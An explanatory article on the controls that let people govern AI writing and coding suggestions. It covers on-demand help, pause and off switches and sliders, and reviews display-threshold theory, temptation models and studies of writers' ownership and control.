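# User controls over AI suggestions: on-demand help, pause switches and sliders, and whether they keep people in charge of the text

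## The controls and what they are meant to protect

User controls over AI suggestions are the buttons, switches and settings that let a person decide when a writing or coding program suggests text, when it stops, and how much or what kind of text it produces. The suggestions come from a large language model, a system that can continue or rewrite almost any passage because it was trained on vast amounts of text. Email services, word processors and code editors now include such models, and they often suggest text without being asked. Gmail, for example, suggests words by default until the account holder turns the feature off, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*.

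Designers defend these controls as a way to keep the writer in charge. Whether the controls do this depends on what "in charge" means, and researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, have meant several things by it.

### One email, four controls

Suppose Nora is emailing her landlord to say that the boiler is broken. Her email program is imaginary, but it combines controls that exist separately in real products. Before she changes any settings, she types "The boiler has been" and gray words appear after the cursor: "out of order since Monday". This is a proactive suggestion, which the system offers without being asked. The gray words become part of the email only if Nora presses Tab, and they disappear if she types something else.

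Nora would rather ask for suggestions, so she changes a setting to make them appear only when she presses a shortcut. Visual Studio, a program for writing software, has a similar setting, a box that users can uncheck so that completions appear only after a keyboard command (Microsoft, 2025). When Nora gets stuck after her first sentence, she presses the shortcut and gets an on-demand suggestion, which the model generates only after she requests it.

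For an experiment in *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that follows the usual cycle of request, preview, and accept or ignore. When the writer clicks a button, a single sentence of at most 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appears at the cursor in light gray. The writer can press Tab to accept the suggestion up to the next punctuation mark, which turns that text black, or ignore it and keep typing. The writer can edit accepted text like the rest of the draft, but nothing on the screen still marks it as the model's.

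Products differ in how much text a user accepts at once. In VS Code, another Microsoft code editor, a programmer can accept only the next word or line of a suggestion from the coding assistant Copilot, or page through alternatives, according to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. Gmail's "Help me write" feature drafts a whole message after the user types an instruction and clicks Create. In Google's older instructions, the user then had to click Insert to put the result into the email. The current page, Google's *Draft emails with Gemini in Gmail*, does not list this step and points users to Undo and Redo for moving between drafts.

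A proactive suggestion appears without a request, but the writer still sees it before deciding whether to accept it. Some designs skip the preview as well. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) compared two interfaces for writing with a model on a phone. One displayed three candidate phrases and added a phrase to the text only when the writer picked it. The other wrote straight into the draft, and a writer who disliked the result had to delete back to the last acceptable word. If Nora does nothing about continuously generated text, it stays in her email, unlike gray text, which enters only when she accepts it.

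Nora now reaches the awkward part about the rent and wants to write it without suggestions. She turns automatic suggestions back on for later and clicks Snooze. This is a pause switch, a control that stops suggestions temporarily. In VS Code, each click adds five minutes, and a Cancel Snooze button ends the pause early. Nora acts first here, and the system produces nothing for her to accept. When the time runs out, however, the suggestions come back without her doing anything.

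A tool can stop unrequested suggestions and still offer help on demand. When VS Code treats an internet connection as metered, for example, Copilot makes no new automatic requests, but the programmer can still ask for a suggestion by command.

An off switch lasts until the user reverses it. If Nora selects "Writing suggestions off" in Gmail's settings, the choice applies on every device where she has signed in to that account. Again she acts first and the system produces nothing, so she types or pastes every later word in the email. But an off switch can turn off less than its label suggests. The Gmail setting controls Smart Compose, which suggests words as she types, and Google documents drafting on request as a separate feature. VS Code users can turn off inline suggestions for one programming language and leave them on for the rest.

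*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes an experimental editor in which a writer who finds her finished email too curt can drag a slider from "casual" towards "formal". Each slider starts at a neutral position and shows short samples of the text to expect at either end. When the writer moves one, the model generates a new version of the draft by activation steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal state as it writes. A comparison view highlights additions, deletions and changes. The writer can then adjust further, reset the slider or accept the draft. Mallavarapu and Gu prefer sliders to typed instructions because many wishes about style are matters of degree, such as a little warmer or much shorter.

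Nora also acts first with the slider, but a single drag can change every line of the email rather than add one gray sentence at the cursor. Without the comparison view, she would have to reread the whole message to find out what she was accepting. Gmail's Formalize, Friendly and Shorten options make similar changes in fixed steps. Other sliders take effect before the model writes. A prototype in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) had "Creativity" and "Verbosity" sliders, each running from 0 to 100, beside a button that made the model continue the writer's story. The settings affected the continuation but not the existing sentences.

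### Three families of control

Some controls in Nora's program set when help starts, others set when it stops, and a third group sets the amount and kind of help.

Request buttons and shortcuts control when help starts, as do settings that fix in advance when the system may step in. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave writers an editor in which they could create their own assistants and choose a trigger for each, such as a pause, a completed sentence or a selected passage. Writers also described in words when help would be useful, for instance when a claim lacked evidence. They therefore set the conditions for help beforehand instead of requesting it each time. When a suggestion appeared, they could ignore it, take it as inspiration, or have the assistant apply it to the document.

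Pause switches and off switches control when help stops. The remaining family of controls sets the amount and kind of help. Its typical member is the intensity slider, which adjusts by degrees a property of the output, such as length, formality or warmth, or how often the system makes suggestions and how bold they are. A frequency slider changes what engineers call the display threshold, the estimated probability of acceptance above which the system shows a suggestion. The families overlap, since setting a frequency slider to zero has the same effect as an off switch.

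Researchers use different terms for whether the person or the system initiates help. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023) uses "push" for suggestions that arrive while the person writes and "pull" for those the person asks for. Zhang, Davis and colleagues distinguish proactive from reactive help. *MindCopilot* (2026) uses a scale. At L0, the assistant responds only to explicit requests. At L1, it predicts what the writer wants from the nearby text, and at L3, its strategy includes deciding whether to intervene at all. Lehmann (2026), in *Functional Design of LLM-based Human-AI Interaction*, uses the older HCI term "initiative", which he defines as the power to do something, and "mixed initiative" for when that power passes back and forth between user and system.

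### Three senses of agency

The controls are usually said to protect "agency", or sometimes "autonomy". Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 HCI papers from 1990 to 2022 and found that only 58 explicitly defined either word. Among other distinctions, they separated feeling in control from actually being able to bring something about, and causing an outcome from questions of identity, including how a technology shapes the values and goals a person comes to hold. The papers also differed in time-scale, from a button press lasting under a second to changes over years.

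These distinctions give someone writing an email three separate things to protect. One is a feeling with two parts, felt control and psychological ownership. Felt control is how much users report having directed the process. Psychological ownership is the sense that a text is "mine", whatever its legal status. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) measures the two separately because it treats control as contributing to ownership but distinct from it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) likewise ties agency to the process of writing and ownership to the finished text.

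Users have authority over the text if nothing enters or changes the draft without a deliberate act on their part, whether or not they feel in control. Independence means that they keep their own views, style and skill after working with the system.

Studies measure feelings of control and ownership with questionnaires, usually with answers from 1 to 7. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), participants rated statements such as "I felt in control during the writing process" and said whether they would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon average four ownership items, which cover ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) uses a seven-item control scale. Its participants also placed a marker on a line between "Me" (+100) and "AI" (−100) to show who led the writing, who controlled the content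 and who the text should belong to.

Scales with similar names do not always measure the same thing. The autonomy score in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) combines an item about full control over the content with one about whether the result matched the writer's plan. A writer could get exactly the text she planned without having controlled much of it. Comparing conditions within one study is therefore safer than comparing raw scores across studies.

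Evidence of users' authority over the text comes partly from the design itself, since anyone can check whether a program can change a draft unprompted. The rest comes from interaction logs, which are time-stamped records of requests, acceptances, dismissals and keystrokes. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon use such logs to estimate the share of words in the final draft that came from accepted suggestions. Companies more often report the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. This rate can mislead, because a program can raise it by displaying fewer and safer suggestions even if users keep no more of the model's text. Researchers also can't tell from a log whether someone pressed Tab after thought or out of habit.

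To measure independence, researchers have to look beyond the session's clicks and ratings. They compare texts written with and without a model, checking for instance whether the assisted texts are more alike. They also ask people for their opinions after writing with a model that favors one side, and compare the answers with those of people who had no such model. The natural test of skill is to give everyone a new task later, without help, and see whether those who earlier had assistance do better or worse than those who did not.

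These measures can move in opposite directions because they have different causes. Nora might request, preview and accept every sentence, and so have complete authority over the email, yet still feel that it sounds like somebody else. People can also feel in control when they are not. Bennett and colleagues describe experiments in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could respond themselves, and slightly delaying the stimulation strengthened their sense of having acted. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* makes the general point that nobody can calculate how much agency users feel from how they and the AI divide the work.

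A writer can have both and still lose her independence. Nora may have meant to ask politely for a repair. If the model suggests threatening to withhold the rent, and she accepts because the text is fluent and she is tired, the cycle of request, preview and decision has worked as intended, but she has sent a demand she would not have thought of. She might then come to believe in it. Switching suggestions off could have the opposite effect, leaving a weak writer feeling less in command of a difficult letter but giving her the practice she needs.

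### How the studies work

In a within-subjects experiment, every participant tries every version of a tool. Each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in talent and temperament largely cancel out and a small number of people can be enough. But participants can tire, or learn something from one version that helps them with the next. To address these carry-over effects, researchers vary the order from person to person.

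A between-subjects experiment assigns each participant to only one version, ideally at random. This prevents carry-over from one version to another, but the groups must be larger because chance differences between people add noise to the comparison.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon combined the two designs. All 176 participants wrote three texts, one unaided and two with different kinds of AI help, but only half received suggestions tailored to a sample of their earlier writing. The unaided text was always an email, and the assisted ones were always a proposal and a cover letter. Differences between the unaided and assisted texts may therefore come partly from the genre, a problem that careful ordering cannot fix.

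In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the machine, so researchers can study a kind of assistance before anyone has built a system that provides it reliably. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) used this method with 14 participants, who were told that an AI assistant would help them explore a data dashboard. The help actually came from a researcher, who watched their shared screen, listened as they thought aloud, chose when to step in and sent chat messages, some of them drafted with a language model. People's reactions to well-timed help in such a study are real, but a human chooses the timing, and a working product may do worse.

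An A/B test is a between-subjects experiment on a live product. A company randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B, often without their noticing, and compares the two groups' logs. The test can include many thousands of people doing their own work, which no laboratory task can match. But the company chooses what to count, and counting accepted suggestions and continued use is much easier than finding out whether a writer's opinions have changed.

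## The theoretical case for letting users decide, and its limits

The argument over whether the user or the software should start a suggestion predates today's language models. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for programs in which people point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see each result immediately. One of his examples, FilmFinder, displayed about 1,500 films as dots and let viewers narrow them down with sliders. He argued that people who can predict what a program will do feel in control and can therefore take responsibility for their decisions. He worried that talk of "intelligent" agents made the computer look responsible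 when a programmer or operator was at fault.

Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act without waiting for a request. One of her group's agents, Letizia, read ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out pages that might interest the reader. Another brought up earlier emails from the same correspondent, in case the user had forgotten to answer one. Maes expected people to need such help because the web was too large and changeable for anyone to keep track of, and most of its users had no training. She answered the objection that well-designed interfaces are better than agents by saying that she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She used the same example to answer the objection that agents make people ignorant, granting that she would never learn about cars but adding that she could call a mechanic and learn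 about other things.

Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes agreed that users must be able to bypass an agent and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted automatic adaptation that users don't see, as long as the program's visible behavior stayed predictable. Maes also limited her claims to tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending web pages. An unwanted writing suggestion usually does little harm too. But the reply about the car applies only to skills that a person is content to do without, and many people who write want to keep the ability.

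### When a suggestion is worth showing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offered a way to decide, at a given moment, whether a program should step in, which neither debater had done. Several of its twelve principles concern what is now called user control. Under these principles, people should be able to start and stop an automated service and dismiss its wrong guesses easily, and the program should take into account how busy the user is.

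His test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the reader was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the reader to correct.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The simplest case has only two options, showing a suggestion or staying silent. Let p be the probability that the user will accept the suggestion, b the gain from a useful one and c the cost of a useless one, and suppose for now that users accept exactly the useful ones. Silence gains and costs nothing. Showing the suggestion is worthwhile when its expected gain exceeds its expected cost:

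p·b > (1 − p)·c

Adding p·c to both sides gives p·(b + c) > c, and therefore:

p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the display threshold. Horvitz's full version assigns a utility to acting and to not acting, when the user wants help and when she doesn't. In those terms, b is how much acting raises utility when she wants help, and c is how much it lowers utility when she doesn't.

Suppose Nora, still writing to her landlord, needs one second to read a suggestion, and a good one saves her five seconds of typing. Then b is 4 seconds, c is 1 second, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, so a suggestion she will probably reject can still be worth showing. Now suppose she is concentrating hard on the sentence about the rent. With a useless suggestion, she loses the second of reading and another five recovering her train of thought, so c is 6 and the threshold rises to 6/10, or 0.6. On average,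 a suggestion with a 0.3 chance of acceptance would save her half a second when she is relaxed and delay her by three seconds when she is concentrating.

The example assumes that a useful suggestion does not break her concentration. If it broke her concentration as badly as a useless one, she would lose six seconds to save five, and showing it would not be worthwhile however likely she was to accept it.

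In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) derived a corresponding rule for programming assistants. Their threshold is the time a programmer spends waiting for and checking a suggestion, divided by the time that accepting it saves. If Nora has no wait, reads the suggestion in one second and would save five seconds by accepting it, the threshold is again 0.2. GitHub has since built a minimal version of their method into Copilot.

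If the program can also ask first, it has three options and needs two thresholds. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it helps less than a wanted one because the user has to answer it. Suppose a small mark in the margin takes half a second of Nora's time when she doesn't want help and saves her three seconds instead of four when she does. While she is concentrating, the program should then stay silent if p, the probability that she wants help, is below about 0.14, show the mark if p is between about 0.14 and 0.85, and display the suggestion itself only above that. In LookOut's manual mode, users could similarly have a red check mark appear on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted.

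### How each control changes the calculation

By using a pause switch, Nora tells the program that c is high for now. She knows that she is about to write something delicate, which the program could only infer from her typing. But the switch is crude because it blocks every suggestion for five minutes, however useful, and then returns c to its old value whether or not she has finished.

With an eagerness slider, users set the threshold directly. LookOut's users could do this by entering two probabilities, one for when the program should ask and one for when it should act, or they could state how much they valued each outcome and let the program calculate the thresholds.

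Setting the threshold well helps only if the program's probabilities are accurate. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a version of the rule that also estimates how likely the user is to need help. They multiply the penalty for missed help by that probability, so the threshold rises as need becomes less likely. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for missed help, the threshold is 0.2 when need is certain and 0.5 when the chance of need is one in four. The test used 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and everyday computer use, and language models judged whether help was welcome.

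When the estimates of need were badly calibrated, a plain threshold of 0.5 beat the more refined rules. It scored 81% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed help and unwanted offers. The rule that adjusted for need scored 70%, and the rule based only on the two costs scored 47%. A user could therefore choose the right point on a slider and still get badly timed suggestions, because an estimate of 0.6 did not mean that users needed help six times in ten.

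*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats permission as a limit on what the system may do. In its framework, the system keeps a separate record of what the user has authorized, and only explicit consent or withdrawal changes that record. A long run of accepted suggestions does not count as consent. If "off" were only a pause with a very large cost c, a program that expected a large enough benefit could override it. Treating "off" as a limit prevents this, as the user's authority over the text requires.

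With on-demand help, the user makes the estimate. She also pays a cost for each request, k, which covers noticing that help might be useful, reaching for the shortcut and perhaps typing an instruction. Asking is worthwhile for her when p·b > (1 − p)·c + k, or:

p > (c + k) / (b + c)

If k is one second, Nora's threshold in the relaxed case doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Even if she judges perfectly, she will not request some suggestions that would have been worth seeing if they had appeared automatically.

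Sliders for length and tone change the suggestion rather than the threshold. A shorter suggestion takes less time to read, which lowers c, but it also saves less typing, which lowers b. A tone closer to what the writer wants raises p.

### Whether the user's estimate is better

On-demand help makes up for k, the time it takes to ask, if the user knows enough that the program does not. Suppose Nora pauses ten times in a relaxed mood, and a suggestion would be useful at three of those pauses. A useful suggestion saves her 4 seconds, a useless one wastes 1, and asking takes 1. If the program cannot tell the pauses apart, p, the chance that a suggestion is useful, is 0.3 every time. It should then show all ten suggestions, which saves her 3 × 4 − 7 × 1 = 5 seconds. If Nora asks only at the three useful pauses, she saves 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 seconds. If she recognizes only two of them, she still saves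 6 seconds, but if she recognizes only one, she saves 3 and would have done better with automatic suggestions.

Users probably know things the program misses. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, choosing from twelve activities. A model that predicted acceptance from the editor's logs alone was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% with the programmers' labels. The time programmers took to check a suggestion was even harder to predict, and the logs explained only about 13% of its variation.

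Inactivity is an unreliable sign that someone needs help, because a person who stops typing may be stuck or may be thinking. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), a study of a proactive programming assistant, participants preferred to try solving a problem themselves before seeking help, rather than have the assistant step in when they might be busy thinking.

But a user can know her own state and still not know that help would be useful. Mozannar and colleagues point out that she needs an accurate picture of what the assistant can do, which may take long experience or training, and that asking can itself break her concentration. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) adds that users of request-only systems must recognize their difficulty and then put it into words. Nora can ask for a synonym when she can't find the right word, but she has no reason to ask for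 help if she hasn't noticed that she left out the date when the boiler failed. People also forget, which is why Maes wanted an agent to bring up unanswered emails.

Research on learning suggests that people don't always judge well when to ask for help. According to the studies reviewed in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), students often fail to seek help when they need it, or keep requesting hints until the answer appears. But proactive help can also hinder learning if it arrives too early and spares students the struggle through which they learn.

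The rule also depends on what b includes. A program that learns from clicks measures whether people accept suggestions, not whether they benefit from them. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the two can differ widely. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each off at every possible length, and scored the pieces with a model trained to predict acceptance. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the top-scoring piece for more than 60 problems lay within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token. Programmers readily accept such fragments because they contain little to reject, but gain little from them. If b is measured in seconds, even a writer who estimates it accurately leaves out whether she keeps her own views and skills.

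### An unused option that does harm

All these calculations assume that a person who doesn't want help can ignore the button and be no worse off for having it. Economists usually assume the same about any added option. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) drop this assumption for people who find immediate rewards tempting.

In the model, a junior researcher chooses in each period between a quick project with an immediate payoff and a long project with a larger payoff in the next period. She starts with little skill. If she works alone, she succeeds with a modest probability and can become skilled by the next period. If she delegates to AI, she succeeds more often but learns nothing. Once skilled, she always succeeds and does better without AI.

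The model treats temptation as a penalty for exercising self-control. The penalty is α(τ − r)², where τ is the highest immediate payoff she could expect from any available option, r is the immediate payoff of the option she chooses, and α measures how hard she finds it to resist. AI raises τ because it offers a better chance of quick success, and τ stays high even if she never uses the AI.

Suppose she succeeds half the time alone and 80% of the time with AI, and that α is 1.5. A successful quick project is worth 1 and a successful long project 2, after discounting for the delay. Before AI arrives, τ is 0.5, the expected payoff of the quick project. If she does that project she resists nothing and gets 0.5. The long project gives her 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5² = 0.625, so she chooses it. With AI available, τ rises to 0.8 and both projects become less attractive to do alone:

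| Project done without AI | AI unavailable | AI available but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.50 | 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.3² = 0.365 |
| Long | 0.625 | 1 − 1.5 × 0.8² = 0.04 |

She now prefers the quick project, although she would still do it herself. Fudenberg and Levine call this "reversal". She leaves the AI unused only if she is patient enough. Using it for the quick project would give her 0.8 in every period but keep her unskilled. Working alone gives her 0.365 now and 1 in each later period, once she is skilled. If she values each period at 90% of the one before, working alone is worth an average of 0.94 per period and using AI 0.80, so she works alone. Her average would have been 0.96 if the AI had never existed, so having it available leaves her slightly worse off even though she doesn't use it.

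The switch between projects depends on squaring the gap. If the burden of self-control were proportional to the gap instead, the arrival of AI would reduce the value of both projects by the same amount. She would be worse off but would still choose the long one.

Less patient researchers do use the AI. Some have it do the long project and so don't learn from the work, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off". Others drop the long project and have the AI do a quick one instead, which they call "discouragement".

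The same model can also produce the opposite result, in which AI leads the researcher to acquire skill that she would otherwise have avoided. This can happen because skill makes the quick project more tempting. A skilled researcher is certain to succeed at it, so she gives up more by turning it down.

Suppose the success rates stay the same, but the long project is worth 4 and α is 3.6. Without AI, the unskilled researcher gets 0.5 × 4 − 3.6 × 0.5² = 1.1 per period from the long project. If she became skilled, she would get at most 1, from the quick project, so she stays unskilled. With AI available, the most she can get while unskilled falls to 0.8 × 4 − 3.6 × 0.8² ≈ 0.90. If she is as patient as before, this drop leads her to work alone for a period, become skilled and get 1 from then on. Fudenberg and Levine call this "encouragement", but she is still worse off than when she got 1.1 without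 AI.

Laboratory evidence supports the assumption about temptation, at least for some people. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave participants a tedious paid task and tempted them with a sensational personal story, which they could read only by giving up some of their earnings. Between 23% and 36% preferred not to have the option of reading it even though they expected to resist. Toussaert then gave some of them the option anyway, and all but one resisted. People who had the option also did worse at the task on average, as one would expect if resisting takes effort. However, most participants did not want the option removed while expecting to resist it, and a sensational story may tempt people differently from a button that finishes their paragraph.

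*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that counts against the theory. In one experiment on fraction problems, 37 people had access to an AI assistant but reported not using it. They later solved 89% of the unaided test problems, compared with 77% in a control group that never had the assistant. This evidence is weak, because those 37 chose not to use the assistant and may have been unusually determined. The test also didn't measure how hard they had found it to resist.

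Freely chosen help can do harm even without temptation. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who feel no temptation and put in as much effort as is worthwhile at the time. Better AI lets them put in less, and because effort builds skill, their skill can decline until they produce less than they did with weaker AI. In this model, the harm comes entirely from using the AI, so offering help that nobody uses does no harm.

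The two models therefore have different implications for the controls. An on-demand button leaves the temptation in place for a writer like Fudenberg and Levine's researcher, and so does an off switch she can reverse in two clicks. She would gain more from a lock that lasts until the draft is finished. Fudenberg and Levine themselves suggest training rules and staged access. But they assume that the researcher delegates a whole task or none of it, so their results do not carry over directly to someone who accepts one sentence and writes the next.

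Aouad and colleagues suggest adding friction to the use of AI, which changes the meaning of k, the inconvenience of making a request. In the display rule, k is only a drawback, and a good designer would reduce it to zero. But if skill depends on effort, a shortcut that is slightly awkward to reach may be worth keeping, because it will sometimes lead Nora to finish the sentence herself.

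## Experiments on who starts a suggestion, the user or the system

Whether writers are better off asking for suggestions depends on how well they judge their own needs and how much effort asking takes, so theory alone can't settle the question. An experiment could, by keeping the model, suggestion length and writing task the same, randomly assigning people to requested or unrequested help, and comparing how much control and ownership they felt. The closest studies either change several of these factors at once or test only one kind of help.

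### Two early comparisons

In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek compared "push" with "pull". They randomly divided 16 American college students into two groups of eight, both working in Google Docs. The push group had Google's Smart Compose, which offered a few words at a time. The pull group had an add-on built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Students in the pull group highlighted some text for context, clicked a button to generate several sentences, and clicked another to insert them.

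Every student wrote two emails of at least 100 words. In one, on a familiar subject, they complained to a manager about failing office computers. In the other, they asked Elon Musk to help pay for a university building.

| | Familiar email, pull | Familiar email, push | Unfamiliar email, pull | Unfamiliar email, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 54% | 35% | 63% | 41% |
| Words per minute | 30 | 32 | 55 | 25 |
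| Median ownership (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Median enjoyment (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The students felt more ownership when the system started the suggestions, contrary to what supporters of on-demand help would expect. They also enjoyed the writing more, although one passage in the paper contradicts the paper's tables on this point.

But the tools differed in much more than who started a suggestion. Some students in the pull group said that inserting several sentences at a time made the work feel not completely theirs. Students in the push group said that Smart Compose often finished words they already meant to write. The length of the suggestions could explain the whole difference in ownership. The add-on also needed at least three clicks, while Smart Compose needed one keystroke. With eight people in each group, a few unusual students could move a median.

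The acceptance rates fit the theory better. If people ask for suggestions when they are ready for help, they should accept those suggestions more often than ones that arrive when the program chooses. Pereira and colleagues explain the gap this way, and add that the push group learned to ignore suggestions that interrupted them. However, several sentences from GPT-3 were also more likely to contain something worth inserting than a few words from Smart Compose, and the researchers counted inserted text as accepted even if the student later deleted it.

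*Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, by Lehmann and colleagues, compares two ways of presenting AI text, not whether the user or the system starts a suggestion. Each of its 18 participants wrote on a phone without AI, with lists of suggested phrases, and with continuous text that went straight into the draft. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an even older model. With the lists, people typed less but still felt that they were the author. Continuous text weakened that feeling, and people edited more.

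The lists appeared automatically when the writer paused for two seconds, so they were not on-demand help, though the writer could refresh them with a button. Both versions with AI therefore supplied text without a request. They differed in whether people approved the words beforehand or deleted unwanted ones afterward. The loss of perceived authorship is evidence about that difference, not about whether the writers should have had to ask for suggestions.

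### Help that came only on request

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon tested on-demand help with far more people and a much better model, GPT-4o. Their 176 participants wrote three texts of at least 200 words each: an email without AI, a proposal with an "Ask AI" button that suggested a next sentence, and a cover letter with an "Ask Emma" button that did the same but presented the model as a coach for style and tone.

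The model's text entered a draft only when the writer had requested and accepted it. Even so, writers' average rating of ownership on a 7-point scale was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writers found the assisted tasks easier, rating their workload about 0.9 points lower, also on a 7-point scale. Accepted suggestions supplied roughly 30% of the words in the finished texts. Quality scores from two trained people and a model were slightly lower for the proposals, by 0.28 points, and not reliably different for the cover letters.

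The writers also made fewer edits with AI but took about as long as without it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon think the writers may have moved their effort from wording to content, although the logs don't record what people were thinking about.

Half of the participants received suggestions matched to their own style. GPT-4o described each person's writing sample by five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the system added the description to its instructions. Ownership was about 0.43 points higher in this group, which recovers a little under half of the loss. Without the matching, cover letters tended to contain many stock phrases about leveraging expertise and aligning with the company's vision.

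The group with matched suggestions also used more of the model's text, by about five percentage points, so their sense of ownership did not depend only on how many words they had written themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to receive matched suggestions, which makes this result more reliable than the overall drop in ownership, which compares an email with two other kinds of document. However, only the matched group had to provide a writing sample, and knowing that the tool had read their own writing may have made its suggestions feel more personal, whatever they contained.

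Zhang, Bu and Dhillon draw five recommendations for designers from this study, the first being that "on-demand initiation preserves agency". But the experiment had no proactive condition, so it is unknown whether ownership would have fallen by more than one point if the same sentences had appeared unasked. The researchers support the recommendation by noting that ownership fell without disappearing. It probably would not have disappeared with proactive help either, since the students who used Smart Compose rated their ownership at a median of 4.5 or 5 out of 5. The questionnaire also asked about ownership rather than control, which is closer to agency.

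The researchers acknowledge that they held on-demand initiation constant, and say that this recommendation rests partly on earlier literature.

Their result instead suggests a limit of on-demand help, since writers who controlled when help started and approved every sentence still felt that the text was less theirs. The different genres may explain some of the drop, but style matching reduced it, which suggests that the suggestions themselves also contributed.

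### Help that nobody requested

By contrast, all the help was unrequested in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 30 people with an interest in fiction and paired them at random. One member of each pair wrote outlines for two stories, spending 45 minutes on each. The other played the AI from a separate screen, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz.

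The hidden helper could see the writer's face and draft and hear the writer thinking aloud. While the text was changing, a language model drafted new suggestions every ten seconds. The helper could choose which to send, rewrite them or write others, but helpers rarely rewrote anything. They sent 486 suggestions over the 30 sessions, typically about a dozen per session. The suggestions appeared in a panel beside the text.

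In one session the suggestions were completions, sentences that continued the plot. Clicking "Apply" added the sentence to the end of the draft. In the other session they were proposals, questions about where the story might go, and clicking "Like" did not change the draft. The order of the sessions varied from pair to pair.

Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with proposals than with completions, and thought the AI had contributed less. They also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. But one writer felt more in control with completions, and several wanted proposals for finding a plot and completions for filling in detail.

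Neither kind of suggestion could change the draft unless the writer clicked, so the writers had full authority over the text in both sessions. But their feeling of control differed. The experiment doesn't show whether the questions or the missing "Apply" button caused the difference, because the two always occurred together.

#### How inspiration changed the trade-off

Across all the sessions, the more a writer credited the AI with contributing, the less autonomy the writer reported. Some sessions broke the pattern, with high ratings for both. Yin and colleagues thought that in those sessions the AI had prompted ideas that the writers then developed themselves, and they devised a score to test this:

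inspiration = creativity gain / AI contribution

The AI contribution here is a calculated figure, separate from the writers' ratings. It measures how similar in meaning each suggestion was to what the writer produced next, added up over the session. Creativity gain measures how much the writer's vocabulary changed after each suggestion. The platform saved the draft every ten seconds, and the researchers compared the word frequencies in each new stretch of text, P, with those in the text before it, Q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another:

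D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) · log(P(k) / Q(k))

The sum runs over every word k in the new text. If a writer keeps using the same words in the same proportions, each ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the gain are both 0. If the words of a story so far are half "ship" and half "storm", and the next stretch is 10% "ship" and 90% "storm", the gain is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

A writer gets a high inspiration score by introducing many new words and copying little from the suggestion. For example, she might read a question about whether the captain wanted the ship to sink, then write a scene about insurance fraud. A writer who clicks "Apply" and continues with similar text gets a low score, because the draft then closely resembles the suggestion.

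The trade-off between contribution and autonomy was weaker in sessions where the inspiration score was high. In those sessions, writers could give the AI a lot of credit and still feel in charge. One writer said the core creative direction had stayed the same even where the AI had completed some of the text.

This account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a correlation across 30 sessions by 15 writers. The study did not manipulate how inspired people were, and someone who arrives with plenty of ideas will probably write a lot of new material and feel autonomous whatever the AI suggests. The formula also builds in part of the result. Dividing by the AI's measured contribution gives a high score to anyone who copied little, and such people would be expected to feel autonomous anyway. That does not explain why some of them also rated the AI's contribution highly, which is the more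 interesting finding. The creativity gain also increases with any change of vocabulary, including a change for the worse.

The interviews offer some hints about timing. After a suggestion, people wrote about 1.2 times as fast as their average for the session, and eight of the 15 said the AI was especially helpful when they were stuck. But one complained that most of the suggested plot twists came too late to use, and another said they came too often. One writer asked for suggestions out loud when stuck. The study gave writers no button to request them, so it can't show whether they would have preferred one.

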